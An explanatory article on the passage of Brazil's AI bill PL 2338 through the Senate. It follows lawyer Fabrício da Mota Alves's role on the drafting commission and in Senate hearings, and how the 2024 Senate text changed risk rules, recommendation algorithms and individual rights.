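# Fabrício da Mota Alves on the passage of Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338, through the Senate and the Chamber of Deputies

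## Mota Alves, the commission of jurists and the origin of the bill

Bill 2338 of 2023 (PL 2338) would set general rules for developing and using artificial intelligence in Brazil. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it in May 2023. The Senate passed a revised text on 10 December 2024, and the bill moved to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. A commission of 18 legal experts, which Pacheco had appointed in 2022, wrote the original text. Its members included Fabrício da Mota Alves, a lawyer in Brasília who had spent more than thirteen years as an adviser in Congress.

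### Career and posts

Mota Alves finished his law degree in 2001 and joined the Senate as a legislative adviser in August 2005. He worked there until January 2019, except from August 2008 to January 2010, when he was on the staff of the Chamber, according to LinkedIn's *Fabricio da Mota Alves*, a 2024 copy of his CV in the files of Anatel, the telecommunications regulator. His time in Congress covered the making of the LGPD, Brazil's general data protection law of 2018. According to his firm's profile of him, Serur Advogados' *Fabricio da Mota Alves*, he took an active part in that legislative process, but the profile doesn't name any provision as his work.

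He then went into private practice, and since January 2021 he has been a partner at Serur Advogados, where he runs the digital law and data protection team. The firm's *Practice Area* lists help with regulators, data breaches and litigation among the team's services. Clients who need such help gain from light and predictable duties, though their lawyers may gain from a law complicated enough that clients need it explained.

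His other posts tied him to groups with different interests in AI regulation. In May 2021 he became coordinator of the LGPD working group of the Parliamentary Front for the Service Sector, a caucus of legislators. Many service companies would have duties under an AI law simply because they use the technology. In August 2021 he joined the National Council for the Protection of Personal Data and Privacy, which advises the data protection authority, the ANPD. He represented the Senate there, so he had ties both to an agency that might oversee AI and to one of the two houses that would write the law. He became vice-president of the federal bar association's digital law commission in February 2023, and in November 2023 he joined a working group on AI in the courts at the National Council of Justice, the judiciary's administrative body. Lawyers and judges also have a stake in the bill, since it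 treats AI that helps judges apply the law as high-risk. These posts don't prove that he argued on anyone's behalf, but they are useful to know about when reading him.

With Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, Laura Schertel Mendes and Bruno Bioni, he also edited *Inteligência artificial e desafios regulatórios* ("Artificial intelligence and regulatory challenges"), which went to press in September 2025 with a 2026 imprint. The book includes a chapter by Mota Alves and Victor Marcel Pinheiro on the enforcement mechanisms of PL 2338 (Bioni, Alves and colleagues, 2026). ABES, the Brazilian software industry association, reported on the book's launch at the Senate on 12 November 2025 and said it had 58 authors. It quoted Mota Alves as saying that the debate "needs to balance innovation and legal certainty". All four editors and Pinheiro had sat on the commission, so the book is in good part the drafters'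 own view of their work.

### The commission of jurists

Pacheco created the commission on 17 February 2022 to draft a substitute text that would fully replace three AI bills already before the Senate: PL 5051/2019 and PL 872/2021, both by senators, and PL 21/2020, by Deputy Eduardo Bismarck, which the Chamber had passed in 2021. Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission. Mendes, a law professor, was its rapporteur, the member who writes the report and proposes the text. In their covering letter to Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022), the members rejected the idea that protecting rights and encouraging innovation are mutually exclusive.

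The commission heard more than 50 specialists in April and May 2022, received over a hundred written submissions and ran an international seminar in June. Five subgroups then drafted the chapters. Senado Federal's *Ata da 10ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) records that the members approved the result without dissent on 1 December 2022. They delivered it to Pacheco five days later.

Mota Alves said at that last meeting that he was among those who had fought to have the commission set up. He coordinated none of the five subgroups, but Mendes thanked him and six others for their active work on the discussions and the drafting. Because the members put their names to a collective text, nobody can safely credit a particular article to him.

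Senado Federal's *Ata da 3ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) reproduces the hearings of 29 April 2022, which Mota Alves opened and chaired. The day's panels covered economic benefits, sector experience and levels of risk. One witness that morning, Gustavo Xavier de Camargo of the technology manufacturers' association P&D Brasil, argued that risk depends on what a system is used for. He contrasted a driverless vehicle sowing seed on a farm with a driverless car in city traffic. He also wanted the law itself to settle how oversight would work, with any central regulator setting the basic rules and coordinating the sector agencies.

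### The panel on oversight bodies

Two weeks later, on 13 May, Mota Alves and Frederico Quadros D'Almeida, another commission member, moderated the panel on that subject. Senado Federal's *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) shows little support for a new agency among the six speakers.

Four of them spoke against one. The academic Fernando Filgueiras said that regulating AI as such would be like regulating the screwdriver instead of the car it helped to build. He would leave price-fixing algorithms to Cade, the competition authority, and medical ones to the health regulators, with a national council to coordinate them. Andriei Gutierrez, for the digital business chamber camara-e.net, and Rony Vainzof, for the commerce federation Fecomercio, wanted broadly the same. Vainzof also wanted industries to write codes of conduct that public authorities could later recognise.

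Raquel Lima Saraiva of IP.rec, a research institute in Recife, shared their conclusion for a different reason. She argued that PL 21/2020 contained no penalties, so an authority would have nothing to enforce, and that the courts could deal with breaches of the law. Rafael Zanatta of Data Privacy Brasil, a research association, considered the choice of authority less urgent than binding duties and money for independent research. Only Paloma Mendes asked for an independent regulator to work alongside the existing agencies. She spoke for GovDados, an association for public data governance whose board Mota Alves had joined that February.

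Mota Alves picked up Saraiva's point and asked the whole panel what exactly a regulator would police, and whether the law should define offences in broad terms, list them one by one, or leave the detail to an authority. He then asked whether Congress could provide for such an authority at all, or give new duties to existing ones, and which public body would house the council that nearly everyone had proposed. Under Brazil's constitution, only the president of the Republic can introduce a bill that creates a body of the federal executive, so a court could strike down an agency created by a senator's bill.

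Filgueiras ran out of time and said only that existing penalties could serve. Gutierrez only speculated that a committee of regulators might discuss how heavy the sanctions should be. Mota Alves's questions do not commit him to a central regulator or to any scale of fines. They do show that, as someone with long legislative experience, he was concerned with whether the legislation could be enforced and whether Congress had the power to enact it.

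Other members argued against leaving everything to sector agencies. Quadros D'Almeida feared that a health regulator, for example, might give up some privacy for better medical results. Clara Iglesias Keller pointed out that councils in Brazilian government usually advise on policy rather than execute it.

The commission sided with the doubters and chose a central authority. Mendes explained in December that somebody had to receive companies' risk reports, keep the list of high-risk uses up to date and check that companies met their duties. The commission also went against its witnesses on liability. Earlier on 13 May, four civil-law specialists had all advised it to keep rules on compensation out of the bill, but it wrote a chapter on them.

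### The bill as introduced in May 2023

Pacheco (2023) introduced the commission's draft in the Senate as a new bill, *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*. Its main provisions are rights for people affected by AI systems, duties that increase with risk, and a central authority that works with the sector regulators.

The rights apply whatever the level of risk. People have the right to know in advance that they are dealing with an AI system, to have its decision explained, to be protected from discrimination, and to have their personal data respected. If a decision has legal effects or significantly affects someone's interests, that person may also contest it and ask for a human review. If a bank refused a customer a loan based on an automated score, for example, she could ask which factors counted most. The bank would have to answer free of charge, in plain language, within 15 days, or 30 in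 complex cases. If human review is demonstrably impossible, the bank must find another effective way to reconsider. A person must make the final decision when it could endanger life or would be hard to reverse.

The duties depend on a classification that the supplier makes before putting the system on the market. The authority may overrule this classification, and a supplier who submits a false or incomplete assessment risks a penalty.

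| Risk level | Rule in the 2023 text | Everyday example | Compensation for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive | Banned | A talking toy that goads children into dangerous stunts | Strict liability: the victim need not prove fault |
| High | Allowed, with an impact assessment and stricter duties | Software that sifts job applications | Strict liability |
| Everything else | Allowed, with basic duties on transparency, data and security | An automatic translator | Fault presumed unless the company disproves it |

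The ban also covers subliminal techniques that lead people to harm themselves, and abusive "social scoring", in which the state ranks citizens by their behaviour to decide who gets services. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only if a specific federal law allows it and a judge authorises it.

The text lists 14 high-risk uses, including school admissions, hiring, credit scoring, medical diagnosis, border control and criminal investigation. It includes driverless vehicles only where they could injure people, which is Camargo's distinction between the farm and the street. It does not include recommendation algorithms, which choose and rank what each user sees on a platform. The authority could add uses after public consultation. The bill has no similar list for the lowest risk level. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) suggested virtual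 assistants, translators and customer-service systems as likely examples under the later Senate text, and they fit the 2023 version equally well.

A company with a high-risk system must document how it works, log its operation, test its reliability, check its data for bias and make human supervision possible. It must also carry out algorithmic impact assessments throughout the system's life, covering the system's likely harms and benefits and the measures against those harms. The conclusions are public, except for trade secrets. Government bodies must consult the public before they adopt a high-risk system.

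The drafters answered Mota Alves's 2022 questions in the bill's oversight provisions. The bill leaves the executive branch to designate a "competent authority" rather than creating an agency, which eases the constitutional problem. It does not mention the ANPD for the role. The authority would issue the general rules, investigate and punish breaches, and maintain a permanent forum with the sector regulators. The drafters chose the broad option on offences, so any breach of the law can bring a sanction. Penalties range from a warning to a permanent halt to the system, and include fines of up to 2% of a company's Brazilian revenue, capped at R$50 million per infraction.

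A 2023 memo by the law firm Campos Thomaz, *Projeto de Lei Sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, described the bill as largely inspired by European legislation. Mendes and Kira (2023), in *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence*, accepted that it mirrors the European Union's AI Act in many respects, including the risk levels and much of the high-risk list. They said it differs in the rights it gives individuals, which could be enforced before courts and agencies. They linked these rights to Brazilian conditions, reporting that 90% of the people arrested in Brazil through facial recognition in 2019 were Black. Mendes was defending her own draft, but the text supports her on this point. Although the risk levels look European, the chapters on individual rights and liability reflect Brazilian consumer and data protection law much more closely.

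### How a bill passes between the two houses

Under article 65 of the constitution, the house where a bill starts votes first and the other house reviews it. If the reviewing house approves the text unchanged, the bill goes to the president, who may sign it or veto all or part of it. Congress can override a veto. If the reviewing house rejects the bill, the bill fails. If it amends the text, even by replacing all of it, the bill returns to the first house, which can accept or reject the changes but cannot write new ones. The first house therefore has the final say in Congress on the wording.

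A bill routinely returns to the house where it began if the other house amends it. For example, after the Senate changed a Chamber bill on climate adaptation plans, the text went back to the deputies for another vote, as Expresso Carioca reported in *PL sobre adaptação a mudanças climáticas é aprovado no Senado*.

PL 2338 began in the Senate, so the Chamber reviews it and any changes go back to the senators. In his preface to the book by Bioni and colleagues, Pacheco was already counting on the Senate to give the bill priority if that happened. The bill follows this route because the commission's draft was filed as a new bill. Had the Senate instead passed the draft as a substitute for PL 21/2020, which began in the Chamber, the deputies would have had the last word. Their strongest power over PL 2338 is to reject it or leave it without a vote, since the constitution sets no general deadline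 for the reviewing house to vote on an ordinary bill.

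## His case to the Senate committee in October 2023

On 17 October 2023, five months after Pacheco introduced PL 2338, Mota Alves defended it before the CTIA, the temporary committee the Senate had created that August to examine the AI bills. The hearing lasted just over an hour. According to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023), the official transcript, the speakers were Mendes, Mota Alves, Bioni, Juliano Maranhão and Thiago Sombra. All five had sat on the commission of jurists, so nobody on the panel spoke for the bill's critics. Mota Alves had about ten minutes and talked mainly about how senators should regard the bill and the objections to it, spending almost no time on individual articles.

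### One text or two

He began by complaining of an antagonistic climate in which people assumed that either PL 2338 or PL 21/2020 had to be better than the other. In his account, Bismarck had proposed what made sense in 2020, the deputies had improved it, and the jurists had then worked on the text that the Chamber approved. He said that the result did not accommodate every interest and that it was up to Congress to continue the work.

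By contrast, Pedro Ramos, a law professor and partner in a firm that advises technology companies, wrote in RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil* that the jurists had preferred to start a new bill from scratch and that their final report didn't justify the choice.

Ramos was partly wrong about who did what. The jurists wrote a substitute text, and Senado Federal recorded in December 2022 that their report would join the files of PL 21/2020 and the two other bills. Pacheco, not the jurists, turned the draft into a separate bill. Ramos has a better case on the missing reasons. The covering letter to Senado Federal's final report explains what the draft does but not why the jurists did not keep the Chamber's wording. Mendes came closer to giving a reason at the commission's last working meeting, where, according to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), she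 called the Chamber's initiative valuable and pioneering and said the commission had tried to take its provisions further.

The table compares the Chamber of Deputies' *Bill of Law No. 21, of 2020* (2020), in the version the deputies passed in September 2021, with the bill Pacheco introduced.

| Subject | PL 21/2020 | PL 2338 in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 articles | 45 articles |
| New rules for AI | Only when "absolutely necessary" | Duties for all systems, with more for high-risk ones |
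| Discrimination | A principle of reducing the possibility of it | A ban on systems that may cause it |
| Explanations | General criteria, where fundamental rights face a relevant risk | The main factors in a decision, for anyone it affects |
| Compensation | Victim normally proves fault, except in consumer cases and claims over public services | Strict liability for high-risk systems, presumed fault for others |
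| Oversight | Sector bodies | A central authority working with sector bodies |
| Codes of conduct | May count as a sign of compliance | May count as a sign of good faith |
| Regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new technology) | A general policy of encouraging them | Rules for applying and taking part |

The two bills share much of their subject matter. Both list free enterprise, human rights and non-discrimination among their foundations, and both require public consultation before regulators issue rules. Palhares and Villela (2023), in *Proposta de regulação da Inteligência Artificial é apresentada ao Senado Federal*, noted that the jurists' report, like PL 21/2020, drew on recommendations from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Mendes pointed out that the jurists had kept the Chamber's exception for consumer cases.

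Mota Alves was right that the jurists built on the Chamber's list of topics, but most of the operative text was new, and some of it reversed the Chamber's main choices. The Chamber had wanted few new rules, fault-based liability and no central regulator. A deputy who had voted for PL 21/2020 for those reasons would hardly see PL 2338 as a more mature version of it.

He also told the senators that they were already revising a text from the Chamber, and he spoke of the bill's return to that house. This was true of PL 21/2020 but not of PL 2338, which began in the Senate. Passing one bill can also end another on the same subject. When the Senate approved PL 2338 in December 2024, it declared moot and archived PL 872/2021, another of the three bills that the jurists had set out to replace, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 872, de 2021* (2021).

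### What the Chamber's vote had settled

Mota Alves next said that nobody was still seriously debating whether to regulate AI, only how. Experts and developers had described the risks, and the Chamber had passed a bill, publicly declaring that it wanted regulation. Sombra agreed that there was no going back, since public bodies such as the federal audit court and the Supreme Court already had AI projects.

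The vote proves less than he concluded from it, because the law the deputies approved had as its first guideline for the state to avoid specific rules on AI unless existing law could not be enforced without them. The deputies had agreed to have an AI statute, but not to give companies new binding duties. Wide use of AI doesn't settle whether companies should have such duties either, because consumer, data protection and civil law already apply to it.

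Other governments were also still holding back. In a note on PL 2338 published a month after the hearing, ABES (2023) wrote that the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and Australia had deliberately kept to principles, guidelines and voluntary agreements until the international direction became clearer. Mota Alves could fairly call that a disagreement about method, but the method determines whether companies receive advice or have an obligation to comply. According to Senado Federal, the committee left the matter open enough to put the principle-based approach on the agenda of a later hearing.

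### Principles and detailed rules

Some critics wanted a law based on principles, which Mota Alves found curious because the jurists' text already had principles, foundations and guidelines. His main argument was that in Brazil even a carefully drafted law may be interpreted in a way that nobody would read in its words. He said Congress had often had to adjust after the courts' constitutional review. He argued that a robust and comprehensive law would give society better tools to demand that it be applied, while a vague one would leave a dangerous margin for interpretation. He added that people complained about the lack of rules on fake news, for example, and then complained again when someone proposed clear rules.

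He gave no example of a court departing from clear wording, and the premise that courts do so can also be used against a detailed law. Judges who set aside clear provisions can do so with 45 articles as easily as with 10, and a longer law gives litigants more provisions to challenge. Detail helps only if it makes it harder for judges to depart from the law or easier to notice when they do. Some of PL 2338 is specific enough to help. A judge can read the word "transparency" in many ways, but one who lets a bank take two months to explain a refused loan has plainly ignored the bill's 30-day maximum. Other parts are as open to interpretation as a general principle. People may contest "unreasonable" inferences about them, and the bill lets the authority decide how quickly companies must report serious incidents.

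Bioni spoke next and said he was seconding his colleague, but his argument for detail was stronger because it didn't depend on what judges do. He said that a law with some procedure in it takes principles seriously, since a principle of non-discrimination achieves nothing unless people can get explanations and companies have to assess their systems' impact. Civil society groups had said much the same to the commission in 2022. In Senado Federal's summary of the written contributions, the digital rights coalition CDR warned that the earlier text might be a set of principles with no effective means of carrying them out.

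The best argument for a short law also starts from distrust of fixed wording. At the commission's own international seminar in June 2022, the legal scholar Mafalda Miranda Barbosa criticised the European institutions for favouring very long lists, which need constant updating as new systems appear. She preferred to define what makes a system dangerous enough for strict liability and let lawyers apply that test case by case, guided by principles. Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell also favoured criteria. She accepted that a list makes the law predictable, but said it misses systems that become risky as they develop or that combine high-risk and low-risk parts. The Rio Times reported that Luísa Canziani, the Chamber's rapporteur for PL 21/2020, had also stressed that the technology is constantly evolving.

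Ramos also argued that a heavy law may strengthen the large companies it is meant to restrain, because they can afford to comply with detailed obligations more easily than small ones can. He didn't want PL 21/2020 either, because he found it too broad and too weak on bias. He called PL 2338 the most complete of the bills, but thought the jurists had overcorrected for the vagueness of the earlier ones.

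The jurists had in fact combined the two methods. Their list of high-risk uses is closed, which Mendes justified in 2022 on grounds of legal certainty. But the authority can extend it using nine criteria, such as the number of people affected and how hard the harm would be to reverse. Before doing so, it must consult the sector regulator and the public, hold a hearing and analyse the likely impact of the change. This process is probably quicker than passing another law, though a new kind of system could spread widely in the meantime.

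PL 21/2020 also did little to support the case for a short law. *Promoting irresponsible AI*, a commentary on the website of the German political foundation Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, argued that the bill's ten articles would weaken rights Brazilians already had. For example, the LGPD forbids processing personal data for unlawful or abusive discriminatory purposes, while the bill referred only to mitigating the possibility of such uses. The commentary also warned that people whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error would have to prove fault. That example is doubtful, because the bill kept public bodies liable for harm their agents cause, and fault would matter only when the state sought to recover the money from the agent. The objection applies better to a job applicant wrongly rejected by a private employer's software, who would not be a consumer and would normally have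 to prove that someone was at fault.

A short law could also have made the employer strictly liable in a single sentence. A law's length and its demands on companies are separate choices, which the two bills happened to combine in opposite ways. Mota Alves's argument supports putting deadlines and procedures in the statute, but it gives much weaker support for the particular duties and penalties in PL 2338.

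### Common standards and legal certainty

Mota Alves told the committee that legal certainty lay behind everything he was saying. He argued that the legislator or the regulator should set parameters beforehand, so that developers could build AI systems from them instead of proceeding arbitrarily. Without a common reference, he said, each regulator and each sector would end up with its own ethical standard. He wanted this certainty to leave room for innovation and called combining the two the great challenge.

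PL 21/2020 partly supports his worry about sectors, since it required sector bodies to establish "rights, duties, and responsibilities" within their own fields. A firm selling the same software to hospitals and banks might have had to follow two sets of rules. Mendes and Bioni said at the hearing that a central authority was the answer. Mota Alves didn't, and a common statute might be enough to address his worry. Bioni wanted one body with a view of the whole field to set minimum standards that sector regulators could build on.

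Maranhão reported that both camps claimed to be protecting investment. Supporters of PL 21/2020 said the detailed duties in PL 2338 would hold investment back, while supporters of PL 2338 said investors could not rely on generic principles. He offered no figures for either view. He complained that neither bill dealt with the institutional obstacles to investment in Brazil, and suggested more flexible public procurement, public money for computing capacity and easier cooperation between universities and industry. He said the commission had discussed rules of this kind but left them out.

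The two camps were also talking about different things, certainty and cost, since a company can know exactly what the law requires and still find it expensive to comply. PL 2338 allows the authority to set different requirements for small companies and startups, but does not oblige it to. Certainty would also take time, because companies would not know exactly how to meet their duties until the authority wrote the rules on impact assessments and on calculating penalties. The 2023 text gave the authority one year from publication before the law took effect.

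### The comparison with the LGPD

Mota Alves ended by drawing on his experience as a congressional adviser. He said Brazilian society understood data protection far less well when the debate began in the early 2000s than in 2018, when the LGPD became law. He still had the papers that industry groups had submitted, and one from 2018 had better technical arguments and showed a better grasp of the law's social and economic effects than one from 2015. He said the same thing was now happening with AI, and that anyone who claimed to know already how to regulate it was badly mistaken.

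Mota Alves had seen this process up close, but he neither quoted the papers nor named the groups that wrote them. Better submissions also don't necessarily produce a better law, and may only show that industry had learned to defend its interests more skilfully. Bioni explained the success of the LGPD differently. He said the deadlock had ended because of an agreement to work from one text, a bill from the executive that was in line with the debate abroad. He concluded that PL 2338 now had to be the starting point. That is hard to reconcile with Mota Alves's plea not to rank the bills, since Bioni was asking the senators to choose one.

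Belli, Gaspar and Curzi (2022), in *AI Regulation in Brazil*, also looked to data protection for lessons, but the data protection law (LGPD) and the AI bill went through different processes. ITS Rio (2024), a technology policy institute, wrote that the LGPD and the Marco Civil, Brazil's 2014 internet law, had gone through broad and structured public consultations. It found participation in the AI debate too, but little diversity, because Congress had relied on hearings and technical notes. Ramos wanted the Senate to invite online comments on each article, as had happened with the Marco Civil, and to hold hearings outside Brasília.

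The Senate had given the CTIA at most 120 days, while the data protection debate that Mota Alves described had lasted about sixteen years. If long discussion improves a law, his comparison supports those who wanted to wait at least as much as it supports PL 2338.

### Gomes's request for specific amendments

Senator Eduardo Gomes, the committee's rapporteur, took over the chair shortly before Mota Alves spoke. After Bioni's speech, Gomes complained that the jurists' report had drawn many warnings but that nobody had asked him to change a particular point. He said one person had spent five minutes telling him what was wrong with the report but could not offer a solution. The committee was heading for a vote and needed something concrete, he said. He asked the jurists to follow the remaining hearings and pass on any specific requests they received.

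His general complaint that the text was too heavy helped the bill's defenders, because it gave senators no specific change to vote on. It also came early, before the hearings for particular sectors. The specific proposals that day came from the people who had written the draft. Bioni suggested defining more clearly how the future regulator should account for its work. Maranhão offered his measures on investment, and Sombra raised the idea of labels and watermarks to help show which company in the supply chain was responsible for what.

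Lobby groups could supply wording when they chose to. The *Nota Técnica* (2021) that Bioni's organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, sent to the Chamber about PL 21/2020 ended with a table of suggested redrafts. ABES also made a usable proposal in a note published in November 2023, suggesting that Brazil presume that a company which follows international technical standards meets the corresponding legal requirements.

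## How the Senate text changed in 2024 and what industry gained

Gomes eventually received the specific requests he had asked for. Senators had filed 198 amendments by the time the CTIA voted in December 2024, and he had changed his text to meet many of them. Technology companies' largest gain was the removal of social media recommendation algorithms from the high-risk list. They also won lighter paperwork requirements, but failed to make the list of high-risk uses exhaustive or to get copyright out of the bill.

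### From the first draft to the September hearing

Gomes released a preliminary substitute text on 24 April 2024, according to comments he received in May from the digital rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR, 2024) and five other groups. He filed a formal report on 7 June and a revised one on 18 June. Two senators then asked for time to study it, and the committee agreed to hold more hearings.

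According to the Senate's log of Pacheco's bill, six of the seven speakers at the 1 July hearing on risk classification came from companies or business groups, including ABES and the CNI, the national confederation of industry. The next day's panel was more mixed, with a trade union lawyer, Reporters Without Borders and a researcher from CDR. On 3 July the speakers included a Google manager, the banks' federation Febraban, and the singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat.

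Gomes read another version on 4 July, and the committee planned to vote the following Tuesday, according to Senado Federal's *20ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). That Tuesday, Senator Marcos Rogério, from the same opposition party as Gomes, asked the committee to postpone the vote, and it did. It held one more hearing in September, on self-regulation. The five speakers included a vice-president of a Washington technology trade body and a lawyer for the CNI.

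### The votes of December

On 28 November Gomes presented a new text. In the transcript, Senado Federal's *23ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), he says that the affected industries were slow to pay attention but made valuable contributions once they did. Senators filed 47 more amendments on 2 December alone, and Gomes responded with another version the next day. According to Congresso em Foco's *Comissão do Senado adia mais uma vez votação de regulação*, the committee was due to vote on it immediately but waited 48 hours because government and opposition senators disputed two points.

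The committee approved another version on 5 December. Brasil de Fato attributed the approval to a deal between government and opposition, for which Gomes removed some passages.

Sources give different figures for the amendments Gomes accepted. The figure of 49 matches the report he first filed for the 28 November meeting. The final list, in Senado Federal's *24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), has 27 amendments accepted in full and 58 in part. Amendment 183 appears in both groups, so the total is 84, out of the 194 that senators had not withdrawn. Some of these changed the bill very little. Gomes counted an amendment on interactive AI as partly accepted, although he left the subject for later study and only added a clause requiring regulators to consider periodically whether the law needs updating.

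The full Senate approved an urgent procedure for the bill that same day, but senators wanted more time to read the text, as Congresso em Foco's *Senado deixa votação de projeto que regulamenta inteligência artificial para próxima semana* (2024) reported. They took up the bill on 10 December. Senado Federal's *179ª Sessão Deliberativa Ordinária* (2024) records Senator Eduardo Girão asking for a debate with 11 business associations before the vote. Pacheco refused, citing 12 hearings before the jurists, 14 before the CTIA and a debate on the Senate floor in June. Gomes added that the associations had been given at least five chances to speak.

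Gomes recommended rejecting all 31 remaining floor amendments, and the parties withdrew their requests for separate votes on particular points. The Senate then approved the bill by symbolic vote, in which the presiding officer asks those in favour to stay as they are and nobody records how each senator votes. Opponents can have their dissent noted, and the official log lists Cleitinho, Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs; texto segue para a Câmara* left out Malta. There is no count of the bill's supporters, or of the senators who would have kept recommendation algorithms on the high-risk list.

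### A recommendation algorithm in each version

The table follows one system, a social network's recommendation algorithm.

| Version | On the high-risk list? | Could regulators add it later? |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | No | Yes, after public consultation |
| June and July 2024 | Apparently yes | No need |
| 28 November 2024 | Yes | No need |
| 3 December 2024 | No | Yes, for example because of a risk to democracy |
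| 5 and 10 December 2024 | No | Doubtful, because amendment 157 calls for a specific law |

The item on the list covered AI in "internet applications", the term in Brazilian law for online services such as social networks. Senator Laércio Oliveira filed an amendment on the subject on 20 June, and Carlos Portinho and Marcos Rogério filed others on 3 July. Gomes accepted none of the three, and the item was still in his text on 28 November.

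High-risk status would have required the network to keep logs, run tests, take measures against bias and carry out an algorithmic impact assessment. Gomes kept these and the other main duties of the 2023 bill in *Complementação de Voto*, his report of 3 December. People affected by a high-risk system may ask for an explanation of its recommendations as well as its decisions, contest them and request a human review. A shopkeeper whose posts suddenly stopped reaching her followers could have used these rights to find out why.

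In the same report, Gomes took internet applications off the list, as Marcos Rogério, Mecias de Jesus and Izalci Lucas had asked in their latest amendments. Gomes called the item too generic and said its imprecision could harm important sectors and freedom of expression. Senator Humberto Costa tried to restore it on the floor but failed.

Gomes also rejected a narrower proposal from Senator Rogério Carvalho to list only large-scale distribution and ranking of content by services that children use or that affect their rights. Gomes answered that the bill's outright bans already protected minors. Those bans cover systems for producing sexual abuse material and systems meant to exploit people's vulnerabilities. They would not require a social network to examine how its ordinary feed affects a 12-year-old, so his answer did not address the proposal's concern.

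Brasil de Fato reported that the CNI, Google and Meta were resisting the bill shortly before the December votes. Another of its articles attributed an earlier failure to hold a vote to lobbying by technology companies and the CNI, and to resistance from the right. The Senate's records identify the senators who wanted the item removed, but no company that asked them to remove it. The outcome suited companies, but some senators also had their own political reasons for wanting it.

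### Amendment 157 and information integrity

Gomes's text defined information integrity as the result of an environment that makes reliable, diverse, accurate and timely information available. On 3 December, his text still allowed regulators to add a use to the high-risk list if it threatened information integrity, freedom of expression, the democratic process or political pluralism. He said the United Nations, UNESCO and the G20 had already discussed information integrity at length, and that algorithms should not improperly filter public debate.

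He also rejected Marcos Rogério's amendment 157 that day. The amendment would have allowed only specific legislation to regulate the circulation of online content where this might affect freedom of expression. It expressly covered the use of AI to moderate and recommend content.

Two days later Gomes reversed both decisions. He deleted the criterion and accepted amendment 157, which became article 77. He justified removing the criterion on grounds of freedom of expression, the same reason he had given for keeping it. The committee had held no hearing in between, so the change looks like one of the concessions made to reach the deal.

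He also deleted article 31, on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or code. The article dealt with identifying foreseeable risks to information integrity, fundamental rights and the environment. The deletion followed from an argument about speech, but it also removed the provision on environmental harm, which nobody had attacked in the committee's debate that day.

Marcos Rogério told the committee that integrity was a relative concept and asked who would have the power to decide what was reliable or accurate. He feared a "ministry of truth". In the written case for amendment 157, he relied on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights to argue that any restriction on expression must be clearly set out in a law, which rules out restrictions that regulators create on their own.

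Costa had taken the opposite view earlier in the same meeting. He said the bill was about the people who produce AI systems and had nothing to do with fake news or who spreads it. He said someone who pays for an AI-written article should at least get accurate information. This argument works well for generative AI, but less well for a social network, which mostly ranks what other people have written.

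A better reply to Marcos Rogério on recommendation algorithms is that high-risk duties require a company to test and explain its system, not to take down particular posts. His worry still has some force, because a regulator deciding whether a network had done enough to protect political pluralism would inevitably be judging how it ranked political speech.

That worry is a better reason for removing the criterion than for article 77, which could obstruct rules that have little to do with political opinion. The Senate kept other grounds for adding high-risk uses, including harm to children and serious risks to mental health. If regulators used those grounds to list feeds that keep teenagers awake at night, a social network could argue in court that the listing regulates content recommendation and therefore needs its own law.

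After 10 December, some general rules still required the network to tell users when they were dealing with AI, respect data protection law and correct unlawful discriminatory bias. The text still listed information integrity among the law's foundations, defined it and included it in the rules on reporting serious incidents. In 2022, CDR had warned the jurists about principles with no effective means of carrying them out, and the Senate came close to passing such principles for recommendation algorithms.

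### Lighter duties and narrower rights

The most far-reaching change was to the preliminary assessment, in which a company determines its system's level of risk. The 2023 bill required it before any system went on the market. Gomes, partly in response to an amendment by Senator Mara Gabrilli, made it a voluntary good practice that can earn the company benefits. Sector regulators may still require the assessment, and a company that skips it must still meet the high-risk duties if they apply. But regulators lose a routine way of finding out which systems need their attention.

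Gomes dropped the requirement for an in-house AI officer and exempted research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real conditions. He also cut what he called excessive demands in the algorithmic impact assessment. Other changes added duties, such as requiring developers of general-purpose and generative systems that pose a systemic risk to supply technical documentation and instructions that other companies can understand.

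Gomes justified the lighter rules by citing what he called the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulating too early may stifle innovation and regulating too late may allow irreparable harm. Izalci Lucas likewise said he had focused on keeping the bill from restricting new technology. The argument is most convincing for the research exemption, since a small company at that stage may not yet have a product to sell. It is weaker for a social network with millions of users, whose effects can already be measured.

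The Senate text cut some of the rights that the 2023 bill gave people affected by AI. The 2023 bill gave everyone affected the right to an explanation, whatever the level of risk, but the Senate text reserves explanation, contestation and human review for high-risk systems. It also replaces the deadline of 15 or 30 days with a "reasonable" period and leaves the details to the authority. The high-risk list no longer names credit scoring, though a loan might count as an essential private service. A customer refused a loan may therefore have to prove that the bank's system was high-risk before she can demand an explanation.

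Workers gained little. Costa and Carvalho wanted the bill's labour guidelines to guarantee human review when an automated system punishes or dismisses someone. Costa mentioned app workers who lose their accounts without knowing why. Gomes rejected their amendments and another on the floor, saying the text already had minimum guarantees and the executive should develop the policy further. He added support for training programmes. Workers still have some protection, because systems that manage or dismiss them remain on the high-risk list and people affected by those systems can ask for a human review. However, under the text companies must take context, risk and the state of technology into account, which gives employers some room to resist.

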